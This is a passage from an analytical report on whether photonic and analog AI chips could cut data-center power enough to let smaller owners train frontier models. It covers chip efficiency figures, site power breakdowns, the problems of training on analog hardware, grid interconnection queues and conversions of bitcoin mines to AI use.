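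Kalinin and colleagues at Microsoft claim the largest gain. They project about 500 trillion operations per second per watt, against 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs, for a machine with 25 optical modules and 100 million weights that would draw 800 watts. The machine they have built holds 256 weights, or 4,096 when it runs 16 small models one after another. To classify a handwritten digit, it needs a digital computer to condense the image first. That step uses 12,544 weights, nearly 50 times as many as the optical part has. The optics seem to work as intended, since the hardware's results matched those of its digital simulation on 99.8% of the images.

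The machine also suits only equilibrium models, networks that repeat one step until their output settles. Standard language models don't work that way. Kalinin and colleagues point to experimental language models with billions of weights that work similarly, so the restriction may matter less in future.

Lightmatter, an American start-up, has come closer to ordinary AI work. Its Envise processor ran existing networks without retraining. On a standard set of small images, ResNet-18 reached 97.8% of the accuracy it has with 32-bit digital arithmetic, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026). Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports 65.5 trillion operations per second from 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is 0.8 trillion per watt, still less than the roughly 1.4 trillion for an H100, a GPU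 from 2022, based on its 16-bit speed and rated power. The comparison is inexact because the number formats differ and Envise is a research chip.

Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* lists 262 trillion operations per watt for Envise, more than 300 times what the measurements imply. Since 262 is exactly four times 65.5, the figure may be a speed with the wrong unit. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues say the processor uses light to distribute the inputs but does the weighting and adding electronically.

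The other photonic processor described in *Nature* in April 2025, PACE, solves optimization puzzles, so we can learn little about language models from its results. Liu and colleagues, who work for its maker, say it was about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs on those puzzles. A more recent prototype, the programmable photonic chip in *LightIN* (2026), works at a far smaller scale, multiplying 4-by-4 matrices. Lightmatter now concentrates on optical links between chips, and its roadmap puts photonic computing in 2030 or later.

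### Analog chips and the problem of training

Analog memory chips are more mature. IBM Research reported that its 2023 chip classified the same set of small images with 92.81% accuracy. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, some of whom work at IBM, report that it performs 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt. That is about twice the figure that Kalinin and colleagues use for GPUs, although the analog chip's weights are less precise and the GPU figure covers a whole system. A twofold gain would help, but a frontier cluster would still need a large data center.

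Language models are harder to run on analog chips because circuit noise damages their output. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) found that unmodified language models perform worse on analog hardware than with 4-bit digital weights. Attention, the step in which a model compares each word with earlier ones, is also difficult because its stored values change with every word. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) proposes memory cells for attention that a chip can rewrite quickly.

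The models tested have nevertheless become larger. In March 2026, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) noted that analog studies of large language models had been limited to models with 1 to 3 billion weights. By November, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, had tested models with 8 billion weights on a cluster of 16 flash memory chips. The chips did the main multiplications and digital hardware did the rest. Llama-3's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while LLaDA's fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. LLaDA first fills in the words with the highest confidence scores and leaves the others open, so an early mistake does less damage.

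None of these chips trained the models they ran. While a model runs, its weights stay fixed, so engineers can adjust the hardware to suit them. In training, the weights keep changing and errors build up from step to step. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one piece of training data pushes a weight up by 10.0 and another pushes it down by 9.9. The correct change is 0.1, which an imprecise circuit can easily round away. The memory devices also can't make very small changes.

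In their solution, the analog arrays do the forward and backward multiplications, while digital circuits calculate the changes to each weight and add them up until the total is large enough to write to the array. In simulations based on measurements of real memory devices, the analog models had a higher prediction error than digital ones. But as the models grew, both errors fell at nearly the same rate, in proportion to N^−0.231 for analog and N^−0.238 for digital, where N is the number of weights. If both trends held up to the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, the ratio of analog to digital error would rise by only about 5%.

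That is probably the most encouraging result for training large models on analog chips. But it comes from five small models, and nobody has repeated it on a physical chip. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) still described training many kinds of model on this hardware as an open problem.

### What would have to be true

An ordinary building would be enough only if the whole site used far less power, not just the hardware that does the multiplication. Lightmatter concedes that moving data would limit efficiency even if computing took almost no energy. Zhu and colleagues likewise warn that published figures for an optical core do not translate directly into the performance of a working system. Judging whether a new chip would save enough power requires a breakdown of the site's power use by arithmetic, memory, signal conversion and cooling.

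The chips would also have to train models. Chips that could only run them might still spread ownership of the hardware used to answer users' questions. They might also take over part of training, since reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts at a task. The rest of the run would still need GPUs or other digital chips, which the owners of large clusters have. A physical analog system that trained a model with billions of weights would make the case much stronger. Tests of training over slow links matter too, because if such training works, small owners might be able to pool their machines.

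Somebody would have to sell the chips openly, at a price smaller buyers could afford. The manufacturing evidence is fairly encouraging. PACE's control chip and the flash cluster's memory arrays use 28-nanometer processes, much older than the one used for the H100, and Microsoft's machine uses consumer-grade parts. More factories could probably make such components, if the designs worked at scale.

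A start-up with a better chip may find it hard to stay independent. Groq, which makes a very fast chip for running models, licensed its technology to Nvidia in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion, and its founder and core engineers joined Nvidia. The license is not exclusive, but a team that might have sold chips to any buyer now works for the market leader. A large customer can also reserve a start-up's output, and Microsoft could keep its optical computer for itself.

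Small buyers would also need working software. Patel and Singh cite an independent test in which AMD's MI300X, a rival to Nvidia's GPUs, reached less than half its advertised speed because its software was immature. Universities usually can't assign engineers to fix such problems, as hyperscalers can. Whether open sale leads to wide ownership will depend largely on who can finance the first large orders and how long everyone else has to wait for chips and electrical equipment.

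Even a cheap, openly sold chip that could train AI models would help small owners only for a while if demand kept growing. Frontier training runs are growing fivefold a year, and at that rate they would use up a hundredfold gain in just under three years. Forecasters expect demand to keep rising. Patel and Singh quote an International Energy Agency projection that data centers' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, and that use by AI-focused sites will triple. Small owners would have longer to catch up if the leaders ran short of money or customers.

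## How much power a new chip could save

A new accelerator would have to cut the power of the whole site about a hundredfold to fit a frontier-size cluster into an ordinary building. But accelerators draw less than half of a site's power, and much of that goes to memory and data movement instead of arithmetic. The two sides disagree largely about how much the power used for everything else would fall along with the power used for arithmetic.

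### Where a site's power goes

Epoch AI divides the peak power of a site filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems into nested parts. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and the links between GPUs. Switches between servers and management computers multiply that by 1.14, which gives the IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4, which gives the facility power:

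1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

GPUs therefore draw 1/2.44 of the site's peak, or about 41%. The first two factors come from Nvidia's specifications and one of its reference designs. The third, the PUE, is the average of two outside estimates, 1.44 and 1.35, and many large sites have a lower one. With a PUE of 1.2, the product would be about 2.1, close to the rule of thumb that a site draws twice the rated power of its chips, and the GPUs' share would be 48%.

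Suppose a new accelerator does the same work with a tenth of the energy. If accelerators draw a share *a* of the site's power, their energy falls by a factor *g* and nothing else changes, the site's power falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/g)

With a = 0.41 and g = 10, that is about 1.6. The result improves if other equipment shrinks too. The table shows this calculation for a one-gigawatt site, in megawatts rounded to the nearest five.

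| Case | Accelerators | Rest of servers | Network and management | Cooling and losses | Whole site | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 410 | 215 | 90 | 285 | 1,000 | |
| Only the accelerators change | 40 | 215 | 90 | 285 | 630 | 1.6-fold |
| Cooling shrinks in proportion | 40 | 215 | 90 | 140 | 485 | 2.1-fold |
| Cooling and network shrink in proportion | 40 | 215 | 35 | 120 | 410 | 2.4-fold |
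| Everything shrinks in proportion | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 10-fold |

Cooling would probably use less power, since a site has to remove about as much heat as its computers draw in power. Network power is less likely to fall, because the amount of data that chips exchange in training depends on the model and how developers divide it. The best guess therefore seems to be that a new chip in a server much like today's would cut power use about 2.1-fold.

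An even more efficient chip would save little more. If the accelerators used a hundredth of the energy instead of a tenth, the 1.6-fold saving would become 1.7-fold and the 2.4-fold saving 2.8-fold. By the same breakdown, the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws 84 megawatts of IT power today would still draw 30 to 36 megawatts, more than any university has available in a campus machine room. The largest owners would not have spare power for long, because at the rate the largest site has been growing, it would use up a 2.4-fold saving in about 13 months.

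This arithmetic assumes that the rest of the server stays the same, but engineers could change it. If one new accelerator replaced ten GPUs, it might need fewer ordinary processors and fewer links per unit of computing. Wafer-scale chips already replace some links between chips with wires on the same piece of silicon. The last row of the table is therefore possible in principle, but it would require a redesigned server as well as a new chip.

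### Memory inside the accelerator

The 410 megawatts in the table include the high-bandwidth memory stacked beside each GPU's processor. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that this memory drew as much as 248 watts on average across three of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, about 35% of each GPU's 700-watt budget. If a new accelerator needed the same memory and used a tenth of the energy for everything else, it would draw only 2.4 times less power than an H200. The site's saving would then be 1.3- to 1.6-fold, instead of the 1.6- to 2.4-fold in the table.

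A photonic accelerator can't easily avoid this energy use. Patel and Singh point out that no practical optical memory exists, so even a perfect optical multiplier would have to get its weights from electronic memory. Analog memory chips have an advantage because they multiply where the weights are stored, but storing GPT-3's weights would take about 44,000 of IBM's 64-core chips. Training also requires storing each layer's intermediate results until the chip uses them to correct the weights.

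Memory could also become more efficient. *RPU* (2026) models a smaller memory stack that uses 1.45 picojoules per bit, compared with 3.44 for the current standard, at 1.81 times the price per gigabyte. If that saving applied to all of the accelerator's memory, the site's total saving would rise again, to between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold. But the stack is meant for running models quickly and holds only 768 megabytes. Other designs put arithmetic inside the memory. Patel and Singh describe one called AttAcc, which does this for attention and improves the energy efficiency of running a 175-billion-weight model by up to 2.67 times.

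GPUs also use a lot of power on things other than arithmetic and memory chips. *AMMA* (2026) describes an H100 computing attention for a single request with a very long text. The GPU drew 693 watts, almost its full 700, while using 5% of its arithmetic capacity. Memory used less than 200 watts. Another 125 watts was static power, which the chip draws whether or not it is working, and an on-chip cache used 130 watts although it almost never held the data the GPU needed.

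Training keeps the arithmetic units much busier, so this is an extreme case. On such a task, a chip that only reduced the energy used for multiplication would save very little power, but one that moved data in a simpler way could save a great deal, even with ordinary digital circuits.

### Converters and lasers

Unlike digital chips, photonic and analog cores need converters between digital and analog signals. Photonic chips also need lasers, modulators that set the light's brightness, and amplifiers that strengthen the detectors' signals. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) uses the term "ADC wall" for the point at which converting the results back to digital form takes more energy and chip area than the analog computation.

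Zhu and colleagues model a converter's power as

P = F × 2^b × f

where b is the number of bits, f is the number of conversions per second and F is the energy per conversion step. Each additional bit doubles the power, so an 8-bit converter uses 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. Reducing the speed saves power too, but the chip then does less work.

In their case study, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues simulated three photonic designs with 8-bit inputs and outputs, assuming ideal passive components. They required a signal 50 times stronger than the noise of the readout electronics, which makes the result about as accurate as digital arithmetic with 4-bit weights. They assumed that, at ten billion samples a second, the input converters use 16 femtojoules per step, the output converters use 50 femtojoules per step, and each amplifier uses 30 milliwatts.

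An 8-bit converter has 256 steps, so by these figures each row-and-column pair needs about 41 milliwatts for input conversion, 128 for output conversion and 30 for amplification. An array with 100 rows and 100 columns would therefore use about 20 watts to do 200 trillion operations per second, not counting the energy needed to produce light. That is 10 trillion operations per joule, or 10 trillion per second per watt. Kalinin and colleagues give 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs, so the converters and amplifiers alone would limit the gain to little more than twofold. Larger arrays would do better, because each converter would serve more multiplications.

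The lasers also draw power. Those attached to silicon chips turn only about 9% of their electrical power into light, so each watt of light takes about 11 watts of electricity. Some designs also heat each weight to hold its value. At 2 milliwatts per heater, the 10,000 weights of that array would draw another 20 watts, as much as all the converters and amplifiers. Materials that keep their setting without power would avoid this, but Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues consider the low-loss ones less mature.

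Their best estimates are up to 15 trillion operations per joule for arrays of rings, up to 10 trillion for interferometer meshes and only 0.4 trillion for photonic crossbars, which lose most of their light in splitting and recombining it. These figures, which leave out the memory that supplies the data, suggest a chip a few times as efficient as a GPU at low precision. That would be useful, but well below the tenfold gain in the table.

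A chip's measured efficiency depends heavily on which parts are counted. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, calculate 47.6 trillion operations per joule for a 16-by-16 core, about ten times the GPU figure. They say this leaves out the laser, drivers, converters and memory. If we add 32 input converters and 16 output converters and amplifiers, using the case study's energy figures, the electronics draw about 17 watts and the core about one, and the efficiency drops to 2.8 trillion operations per joule. Even that is probably too high, because the core would run at fifty billion samples a second, and converters probably use more energy per step at that speed.

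### When light might still win

System-level modeling by Zhu and colleagues is more favorable to photonics. They simulated eight 8-by-8 photonic cores running at 5 gigahertz, with 12 colors of light and 8-bit precision, and counted the energy used by the lasers, modulators, detectors, converters and memory. They tested each design on two tasks with the same number of multiplications. One used a fixed matrix of weights, and the other was part of an attention calculation, in which both sets of numbers being multiplied change as the text goes on.

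One of the three designs, a crossbar that uses fast modulators for both sets of numbers, was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200. Interferometer meshes couldn't run attention, because a computer has to calculate the settings for each new matrix, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12-by-12 matrix. Light crosses the chip in less than a tenth of a nanosecond. In all three designs, conversion and modulation used more energy than the lasers or data movement, and efficiency fell steeply as precision rose.

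The crossbar's good result calls for some caution because Zhu and several coauthors designed it, and the comparison sets a simulated photonic system against Nvidia's published peak figures. It also covers only small parts of running a model and no training. Still, the result shows that counting the converters doesn't always make a photonic design lose.

Patel and Singh cite an analysis of "optical transformers" by Anderson and colleagues, who found that light saves energy chiefly with large models and large batches, when the chip can spread the fixed energy used for conversion over many multiplications. Frontier training uses both, so it might suit photonic chips better than many smaller jobs do, if the chips could meet the precision that training requires.

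### Why training is harder than running a model

To train a network, a computer runs it forward and compares the output with the right answer. It then sends the error backward through the layers, a method called backpropagation, to work out how each weight should change. This set of changes is called the gradient. The computer averages the gradient over a batch of examples, adjusts the weights and starts again.

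Gradients need more precision than the other numbers in this process. Wu and colleagues tested this on a small digital language model by reducing different kinds of numbers from 16 bits to 8. Reducing the weights or the intermediate results hardly affected the final error, but reducing the gradients badly damaged training, because opposing changes nearly cancel and rounding loses the small remainder.

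Noise makes this worse. In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026), the chip estimates gradients by changing its weights at random and measuring how the error changes. The signal was 0.022 times as strong as the noise, so training from random starting weights would have been "effectively a random walk". If that ratio compares amplitudes, the chip would have to average about 2,000 measurements to make the signal as strong as the noise. An Nvidia A100 therefore trained the network for about 4.7 hours, and the photonic system made only the final adjustments.

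Drift is another problem, because the settings of analog devices can change with time and temperature. The output of Ren and colleagues' devices varied by only 0.05% over two hours, but a frontier run may last three months, over a thousand times as long. Training can partly correct slow drift, since each gradient reflects the weights as they actually are, but frequent recalibration would take time and energy.

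Training requires frequent weight updates, which chips for running models seldom have to make. Phase-change materials hold a weight without power but wear out after too many changes, so Zhu and colleagues doubt that they suit training. Lithium niobate handles frequent updates much better. Rewriting all 256 weights in Ren and colleagues' core takes about 92 picojoules, so a million rewrites a second would use less than a tenth of a milliwatt, not counting the converters that set the voltages.

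Many chip designers therefore focus on chips for running models rather than training them. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* notes that running models can account for more than 90% of a system's energy and cost at scale. A chip that could only run models would still affect training indirectly, because a firm could use the power it saved to run more GPUs for training. Firms with the most users could free up the most power this way.

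### The best training results so far

Photonic chips can now train neural networks by backpropagation, but only very small ones. The network trained in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025) had two inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, with 24 weights between them. A microcontroller computed the final activation and the error. On two simple classification tasks, the chip did as well as an ideal digital model. Training on the hardware itself also had the advantage of compensating for the chip's manufacturing flaws. But Ashtiani and colleagues call a general photonic processor that could compete with GPUs "a distant goal".

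Ren and colleagues trained a slightly larger network, with 65 adjustable values, to separate two groups of points. After 80 updates it classified 94% of its 200 training examples correctly. They also ran a small language model that sorts news articles, using the chip for matrix multiplication and ordinary electronics for the other steps. It scored 90.5% on 200 test articles, compared with 93% for the electronic version.

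The chip's reported precision is just over 8 bits for single multiplications and about 10 bits for sums. Both figures are based on the typical error. By that measure, a number rounded to 8 bits in the ordinary way would score about 9.8, so the chip's multiplications are somewhat less precise than 8-bit digital arithmetic.

The simulation by Wu and colleagues is still the best evidence for large models, but it leaves the gradients to digital circuits, which reduces the possible energy saving. The forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient each require about the same number of multiplications in the layers they studied, so about a third of the multiplications stay on digital hardware. If the analog part used a tenth of the energy, the total energy for multiplication would fall only 2.5-fold. If the whole accelerator's energy use fell by that much, the site's would fall between 1.3-fold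 and 1.6-fold.

The simulation also assumed 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters, but Wu and colleagues did not model the energy these converters would use. By the formula above, a 16-bit converter uses 256 times as much power as an 8-bit one. With the case study's figure of 15 femtojoules per step at a billion samples a second, the input converters alone would limit a 256-by-256 array to about 0.5 trillion operations per joule, which is worse than an H100. This estimate is crude, and Wu and colleagues plan to lower the converters' precision. They state that they have shown the training method works, not that it saves energy.

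Other training methods might need less precision. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* describes one that adjusts each weight using voltages measured across that weight's own device, so the chip doesn't have to send errors back through the network. Wu and colleagues did not use this method for their language models.

### What measurement would settle it

The most useful measurement would be the energy a whole system uses to train a model of a given quality. It would have to include the energy used by memory, converters, lasers, ordinary processors, the network and cooling, and the energy spent on calibration, failed runs and any earlier training on GPUs. The systems being compared would also have to finish in about the same time, since a chip that used half the power but took three times as long would use more energy.

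Comparing models of equal quality matters as much as counting all the equipment. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the largest analog model had a prediction error of 4.87 and its digital equivalent 4.55, a difference of 7%. By their scaling trend, the analog model would need about a third more weights to match the digital one. The rule they followed increases the training data in proportion to the number of weights, so training the larger model would take about 1.8 times as much computing. That is more than the 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold saving we just calculated, so the site would use more energy than it does with GPUs.

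This result depends on small simulated models and an assumed tenfold gain, so it could easily be wrong for a mature system. A few final days of digital training might recover much of the lost quality. A developer could test the result without a frontier cluster by training a model of 100 million weights on a physical analog or photonic machine and again on GPUs. Both runs would use the same text and stop at the same prediction error, and the developer would measure all the electricity each system used. None of the photonic and analog projects described here has reported such a comparison. Repeating the test at a billion weights, and then at ten billion, would show whether the saving grows or disappears with size.

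## Grid connections and on-site power

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would still draw more than 30 megawatts if its chips were ten times as efficient as a GPU. Its owner would need a large grid connection, which now takes years to get in many places. Whether the wait protects the largest firms depends on how utilities treat large and small sites, and on who applied early.

### From request to power

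A developer first asks the local utility for a specific amount of power at a specific site. Engineers then study whether the grid could supply it at times of heavy demand, or just after a line or power plant has failed. If it couldn't, they work out which lines and substations to upgrade, what that would cost and how long it would take. Once someone agrees to pay for the upgrades, the utility builds them, and the grid operator gives permission to switch on, a step known as energization.

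The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes who pays for grid upgrades in PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. A customer that asks PJM for new transmission service pays the full cost of the minimum upgrades needed to provide it. But when a local utility plans upgrades for its own customers, everyone in its zone shares the cost, and PJM spreads the cost of regional projects more widely still.

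Until a few years ago, one veteran developer could get power almost anywhere in the United States within a year. Upgrades and connection may now take five to seven years or more, according to *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Department of Energy. The developer sells space in its buildings only two or three years before they are finished. Developers therefore apply for power in several places at once and build wherever they can get it first.

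### The queues in Texas, PJM and Great Britain

The longest queue is in Texas. ERCOT (2026), the operator of most of the state's grid, reported that large users had asked for more than 438 gigawatts by the middle of 2026, about five times the highest demand it has ever served. Data centers made nearly 90% of those requests. The queue was 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

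Much of this is speculative, though nobody knows exactly how much. Some analysts cited by Powell and colleagues think developers may file as many as ten requests for every data center they build. If that ratio held in Texas, about 44 gigawatts would be built, still half the state's record demand. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that by autumn 2025 the queue included 80 projects of more than a gigawatt each. A year later, Epoch AI's ranking listed only two sites worldwide with more than a gigawatt of IT power.

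Very little of the queue has reached the last step. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that compiles ERCOT's slides, counts 9.0 gigawatts with approval to energize in March 2026 and 3.9 gigawatts in operation. Most of the requests were less than two years old, so the rest aren't necessarily speculative.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, used to study requests to connect to the grid one at a time, but each new project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it. In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a system that studies projects of 75 megawatts or more in batches. Developers had until July 10 to submit their studies for the first batch, Batch Zero. ERCOT planned to tell them in spring 2027 how much power each could have, and to publish a final transmission plan that fall. A newcomer that missed the deadline can't apply until summer 2027.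 If the next batch takes equally long, its plan will come out in late 2028, and utilities will then have to build the lines.

Even that timetable may slip. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to verify data center projects before advancing any of them (ERCOT, *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes*, 2026). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the order could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). ERCOT aims to report on its audit on December 10. The state resumed reviewing data centers' environmental permits in November (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026), but projects in Batch Zero must still pass ERCOT's verification.

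PJM has no single queue for new loads, because developers apply to its member utilities, each with its own procedures. The best substitute for queue data is PJM's forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. Such forecasts depend on how utilities treat speculative requests. Powell and colleagues cite a survey of 24 utilities in which ten counted data center requests in full, eight discounted them and six left them out. Companies have complained to FERC of significant delays in PJM, but the wait varies by utility.

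In Great Britain, the queue of large electricity users waiting for grid connections also grew, from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, according to the energy regulator, Ofgem. Requests for about 140 proposed data centers totaled some 50 gigawatts, more than the country's recent peak demand. Ofgem believes that many requests in the queue are speculative and has consulted on ways to remove them.

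### Where the federal rules stand

US federal rules for large loads are unfinished. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting them. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, which don't include ERCOT, to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, the orders themselves did not change any rules.

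Grid operators filed proposals with FERC on November 16 to change how large loads connect to the grid. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible loads and on rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity. FERC has not yet decided on the proposals.

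In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan, finding that those parts intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. The plan would have let PJM curtail large loads that had no new generation to match them (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

FERC also said that it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. That is reasonable, since firms have spent money relying on them, but new rules will therefore mostly affect newcomers. ERCOT similarly lets projects that had completed certain studies enter Batch Zero as "base load", which preserves the capacity those studies gave them. Other projects may get all the power they requested, some of it, or a place in a later batch.

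### Whether size helps

There is little sign that large sites pay less per megawatt for grid connections than small ones, as they would if connections had economies of scale. One large site needs fewer applications than several small ones, but it is more likely to need new high-voltage lines, which a small site may avoid by using spare capacity nearby.

The cost of these upgrades is large for a utility but small for the owner of a frontier cluster. FERC quotes an estimate by Buckeye, a power cooperative, that 10 gigawatts of load growth in Virginia's Dominion zone, mostly from data centers, led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM, or $1.2 million per megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had cost about $38 million per megawatt of IT power by October 2026, so paying for transmission at Buckeye's estimated rate would have added only about 3%.

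Study fees are smaller still. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, can require up to $335,000 in application fees and study deposits for a large load, about the price of a dozen H100s.

Size can also make a site harder to operate. In Virginia, brief disturbances on the grid have caused data centers to switch to backup power all at once, leaving power plants generating electricity that nobody was using. SPP now requires large loads to change their demand by no more than 20 megawatts a minute unless it directs otherwise. Under that rule, a 50-megawatt site could shut down in two and a half minutes, while a one-gigawatt site would need 50.

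The large firms' advantage is therefore mostly a head start, although money also helps a firm get ahead in the queue by letting it secure land in several states and apply in all of them. Batch Zero developers will have to post financial security and prove that they control their sites, and under FERC's proposals large customers would guarantee the utility a minimum payment, also backed by security, according to the law firm White & Case. These requirements discourage serious developers with little capital as well as speculators. Texas dropped a non-refundable connection fee from its rules in September, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). That helps small developers, but it also makes speculative requests cheaper.

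### Gas plants and interruptible power

A firm that can't wait for the grid can generate its own power, as OpenAI planned to do at first in Abilene. ERCOT's new rules subtract a site's own generation from the transmission capacity it needs, so a developer who builds a power plant can connect a larger load. SPP has a fast process for power plants that serve only a large load no more than two substations away. MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, planned a similar one for plants that share a site with the load and send nothing to the wider grid, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

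Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new data centers must provide generation or storage to match the demand they add. A rule like this favors firms that can finance a power plant as well as a data center and can get turbines, which also have long waiting times.

On-site generation doesn't always remove the need for a grid connection. Powell and colleagues ask what happens when a site's own plant fails. If the site then draws from the grid, the grid operator has to keep capacity ready for it. A site that never uses the grid avoids the connection queue, but it has to build enough spare generation to cover its own breakdowns.

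Customers can also connect sooner by accepting interruptions. ERCOT will let a customer use part of the grid before all the upgrades are finished, if ERCOT can reduce the customer's demand when local lines are under strain. SPP offers interruptible service for up to seven years while a customer arranges firm supply.

The interruptions could be small. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that existing US power systems could serve 76 gigawatts of new load if that load gave up an average of 0.25% of its energy use each year. At that rate, a three-month training run would lose the equivalent of about five hours. But the estimate covers only generation capacity and leaves out transmission limits, which often delay particular sites.

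AI clusters can reduce their power demand on request, at least on a small scale. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. A frontier training run is less convenient to slow down because thousands of chips work on a single job. But operators can save its progress and resume it later, so the main drawback is that expensive chips sit idle.

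Large firms can probably handle power interruptions better than small ones, since they can move some work to other sites. A cheap new accelerator would narrow this gap. If the chips in a small cluster cost a tenth as much, so would leaving them idle for a few hours, and the owner might accept interruptible power to start earlier.

### What a more efficient chip would change

The 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example draw 84 megawatts of IT power today, or about 109 megawatts for the whole site at a PUE of 1.3. If a new chip did the same work with a tenth of the energy and the servers around it stayed much the same, the site would draw 45 to 53 megawatts, by the earlier breakdown. Several of the special procedures for large loads begin at 50 or 75 megawatts, so the reduction could bring the site below some of those thresholds.

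| Rules | Where they begin | 20-megawatt site | 50-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's batch study | 75 megawatts | Exempt | Exempt |
| FERC's proposed definition of a large load | 50 megawatts, above 69 kilovolts | Exempt | Covered |
| SPP, above 69 kilovolts | 50 megawatts | Exempt | Covered |
| SPP, at 69 kilovolts or below | 10 megawatts | Covered | Covered |

In Texas, a newcomer with such a site could avoid the batch process. It would still need a study by the local utility, and ERCOT has applied some requirements to loads as small as 20 megawatts. ERCOT estimates that 50 megawatts could power about 12,500 homes at peak demand, so the nearest substation might not have enough capacity. But a developer who needs only 20 to 50 megawatts can consider far more sites and has a reasonable chance of finding one that doesn't need a new transmission line.

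In this best case, newcomers could build a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents without joining the longest queues, and the head start of firms with gigawatt connections would matter much less to them. They would still not be at the frontier, because Colossus 2 already has nearly 15 times as much computing capacity.

Firms that already have grid connections would get more computing from each one. With the same chip, a one-gigawatt site could do the work of 2.1 to 2.4 gigawatts of today's equipment. The owner would gain the equivalent of more than a gigawatt of today's equipment without applying for more power, while a newcomer using the chip would have to apply for more than 500 megawatts to match that gain.

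Whether the queues would shrink depends on how quickly demand grew in response. Powell and colleagues describe a period until 2017 when US data centers' total energy use stayed fairly stable because more efficient equipment offset most of the growth in computing. Demand then grew faster than efficiency improved as AI servers came into use. Data centers' share of US electricity rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%.

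A sudden tenfold improvement could bring back the earlier pattern for a while, especially if the leading firms ran short of customers. Developers might then withdraw requests, which would move newcomers up the queue. But if the leading firms used all their power and kept asking for more, a newcomer needing a large site would wait about as long as it does now.

### What bitcoin mines kept and what they rebuilt

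A grid connection can remain useful after the hardware changes, as Bitcoin mining shows. Mining chips do one kind of calculation and are useless for AI, but several mining companies have leased out, for AI use, their land, substations and rights to draw power.

The clearest example is TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in western New York. Its high-voltage lines carried power away from a coal plant until the plant closed, and later supplied a bitcoin mine. In August 2025 TeraWulf agreed to provide more than 200 megawatts of IT power there to Fluidstack, a cloud company.

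Much of the rest had to be new. Mines are often simple sheds or containers cooled by large fans, and their owners can switch them off when electricity is expensive. TeraWulf put the AI equipment in new buildings with liquid cooling. AI tenants also want backup power, fast fiber links and wiring for racks that draw over 100 kilowatts each. Loans for this work depend heavily on who the tenant is.

A smaller share of the grid power may reach the computers after a mine is converted to AI computing. Cipher, another mining company, agreed in September 2025 to supply Fluidstack with 168 megawatts of IT power at Barber Lake, in Texas, using up to 244 megawatts from the grid. The site may therefore draw up to 1.45 megawatts for each megawatt of computing, while a mine cooled by fans needs very little power beyond what its machines use.

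Barber Lake had a grid connection but had never been a working mine. Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana, where Fluidstack leased 245 megawatts of IT power in December 2025, was also new. These two deals are evidence that mining companies are good at finding power and that AI firms will pay for it. Only Lake Mariner is evidence that a grid connection keeps its value when one kind of hardware replaces another. But switching from GPUs to photonic or analog chips would probably be a smaller change than switching from mining to AI, so a connection should keep its value at least as well.

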